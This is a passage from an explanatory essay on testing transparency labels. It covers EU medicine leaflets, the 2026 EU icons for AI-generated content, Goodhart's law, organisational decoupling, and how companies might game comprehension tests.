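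Companies normally need to test only one language version, and must then make sure the translations are faithful. They can sometimes rely on a test of a similar leaflet, a practice called "bridging". Both rules save money, but patients may get a text that nobody has tested on people like them.

The biggest limitation is that participants read the leaflet because an interviewer asks them to. The test measures how well people understand the leaflet when they are looking for an answer, but it can't show how many patients throw it away. In 2017, after more than a decade of compulsory testing, the European Commission reported to the European Parliament that the language in leaflets was often too complex and the layout not always user-friendly. These problems particularly affected older people and those with low literacy. Testing had not made leaflets easy to read, though they might have been worse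 without it.

### Were the EU's AI icons tested on people?

Before publishing the icons in June 2026, the European Commission had researchers test several designs in multiple EU countries. According to the annex to the Code of Practice, the tests covered whether people noticed, recognised and understood the icons, and how the icons affected trust and the perceived authenticity of the content.

People noticed all the icon designs, but PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports that adding a text label such as "modified" to the basic icon improved performance on every measure. The final set therefore includes one icon with "AI" and "generated", one with "AI" and "modified", and a basic icon.

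The code does not require the version that worked best. Companies that sign the section on labels must include the letters "AI", but the explanatory word is only encouraged. One possible reason, which PPC Land attributes to the law firm Bird & Bird, is that calling a work "generated" could weaken its owner's claim to copyright. That reason would be about protecting publishers and would not rest on any finding about readers.

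PPC Land also mentions research from 2026 in which reader trust was lower with long disclosures than with brief ones. A company that measured trust might therefore use only the two letters, while one that measured comprehension would add the word.

The annex gives no sample size, scores or pass mark, although it promises that the findings and method will be made public. It is therefore hard to judge how well people understood the icons. A high score for understanding "AI-generated" might mean only that people knew AI had made the picture, which earlier experiments had already shown. The code's authors acknowledge that the label is not meant to tell people how trustworthy the content is, so a good test would find out whether readers know this too. For the flood picture, it could ask:

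- Did a camera record this scene?
- Does the label tell you whether the street flooded?
- If the next picture has no label, what do you know about how somebody made it?

The correct answers are "no", "no" and "very little". People who get only the first right have understood the words but could still draw false conclusions from them.

Companies may also design their own labels if they follow the code's rules on design and placement. They commit to checking that they have applied those rules properly, but not to testing the label on readers. In a submission to the EU's AI Office, AlgoSoc had called user testing before deployment "essential". The European Commission says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so it could add a testing requirement later.

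The Commission has done similar research for other labels. *Design and behavioural research study to create an EU harmonised label* (London Economics, 2025) tested whether consumers could recognise and understand a new label for durability guarantees and a notice about their legal rights. Testing notices on people is a normal part of EU policy, but for AI-generated content the Commission has tested only its own icons, not other organisations' labels.

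### Goodhart's law and decoupling

A good measure can get worse once people have a reason to score well on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in the 1970s, when governments tried to control inflation by targeting the money supply. The statistical link between the two had looked reliable but broke down once officials relied on it. The best-known wording of *Goodhart's law*, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

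The law holds because a measure is usually only a sign of what people care about. Before anyone required a section on limitations in model cards, a developer who wrote one had probably thought about the model's limits, so the section was a good sign of care. Once customers demand the section, a developer can write it without thinking about those limits. More model cards then include the section, but readers learn less from it. P3P's privacy codes became less informative in the same way when browsers began to block cookies that came without acceptable codes.

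*Decoupling* is a related idea from sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, not because the procedures help with the work. If a procedure conflicts with the work, an organisation can decouple the two by keeping the procedure for show and working as before. For example, an insurer might satisfy its regulator with a policy that a human reviews every rejection, but save money by having claims handlers approve each rejection in three seconds.

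The accounting scholar Michael Power applied similar ideas to inspections in *The Audit Society* (1997). He noted that auditors often can't examine an organisation's work, so they examine its system for controlling the work. For instance, they check that a hospital has a procedure for recording errors, not whether patients are safe. Power saw two ways for this to go wrong. Audits can become decoupled from the work and change nothing, or they can *colonise* it, so that employees organise their work around what auditors can check.

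Both could happen with AI transparency. Decoupling would produce perfect logs that nobody reads. With colonisation, which would be subtler, a team might spend its limited budget on a watermark that survives one more kind of compression, because an auditor can test that, instead of on a label that more people understand.

Goodhart's law and decoupling need different remedies. If people are gaming a measure, a better or less predictable one may help. But if an organisation keeps its procedures separate from its work, somebody has to examine the work itself, because even a perfect measure of the procedures will not reveal the problem.

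### Would companies game comprehension scores too?

If regulators required companies to show that people understood their labels, companies would have the same incentive to score well at the lowest cost. They could ask trivial questions, recruit well-educated participants, coach people beforehand or repeat a test until they passed by chance. If a warning that only 70 percent of people understand has a 24 percent chance of passing each test, a company that runs three separate tests without improving the warning has about a 56 percent chance of passing at least once.

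Leaflet testing has some protection against this. The guideline forbids easy questions written just to ensure success, and companies must send the regulator the questions, the answers, the interviewer's notes and every version of the leaflet they tested. The regulator can then spot a question that was too easy or a suspicious number of attempts. Regulators of AI labels could go further by writing the questions themselves and having someone else choose the participants.

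Companies could also change the message to suit the test. "AI-generated" is easier to understand than "AI filled in the background of this photograph, but the people are real." A company that had to reach 80 percent on the test might choose the simpler label and leave out what readers most need to know. Nguyen's concern about experts applies here, since people can score well on a message because it contains little to understand. A comprehension test is therefore safe only if someone other than the company decides what readers need to know.

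Comprehension is harder to fake than the presence of required information, because a developer can fill in a required field without changing what any reader knows. To score well on a comprehension test with well-chosen questions, the developer has to get real people to answer correctly, and the easiest way to do that may be to write a clearer label. Writing a label to raise the score does little harm if the questions cover what people need to know.

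Discernment scores are even harder to fake if the company doesn't know which images the test will use. But these tests cost more, and they make sense only for signals meant to help people judge claims. A practical arrangement would be to run cheap software checks on every file, comprehension tests on each new label design, and occasional independent experiments on discernment. For decisions about people, reviewers could examine a random sample of rejected insurance claims, including those nobody appealed, and count how many mistakes the insurer had corrected. To exaggerate that number, the insurer would have to mislead a reviewer who has the files.
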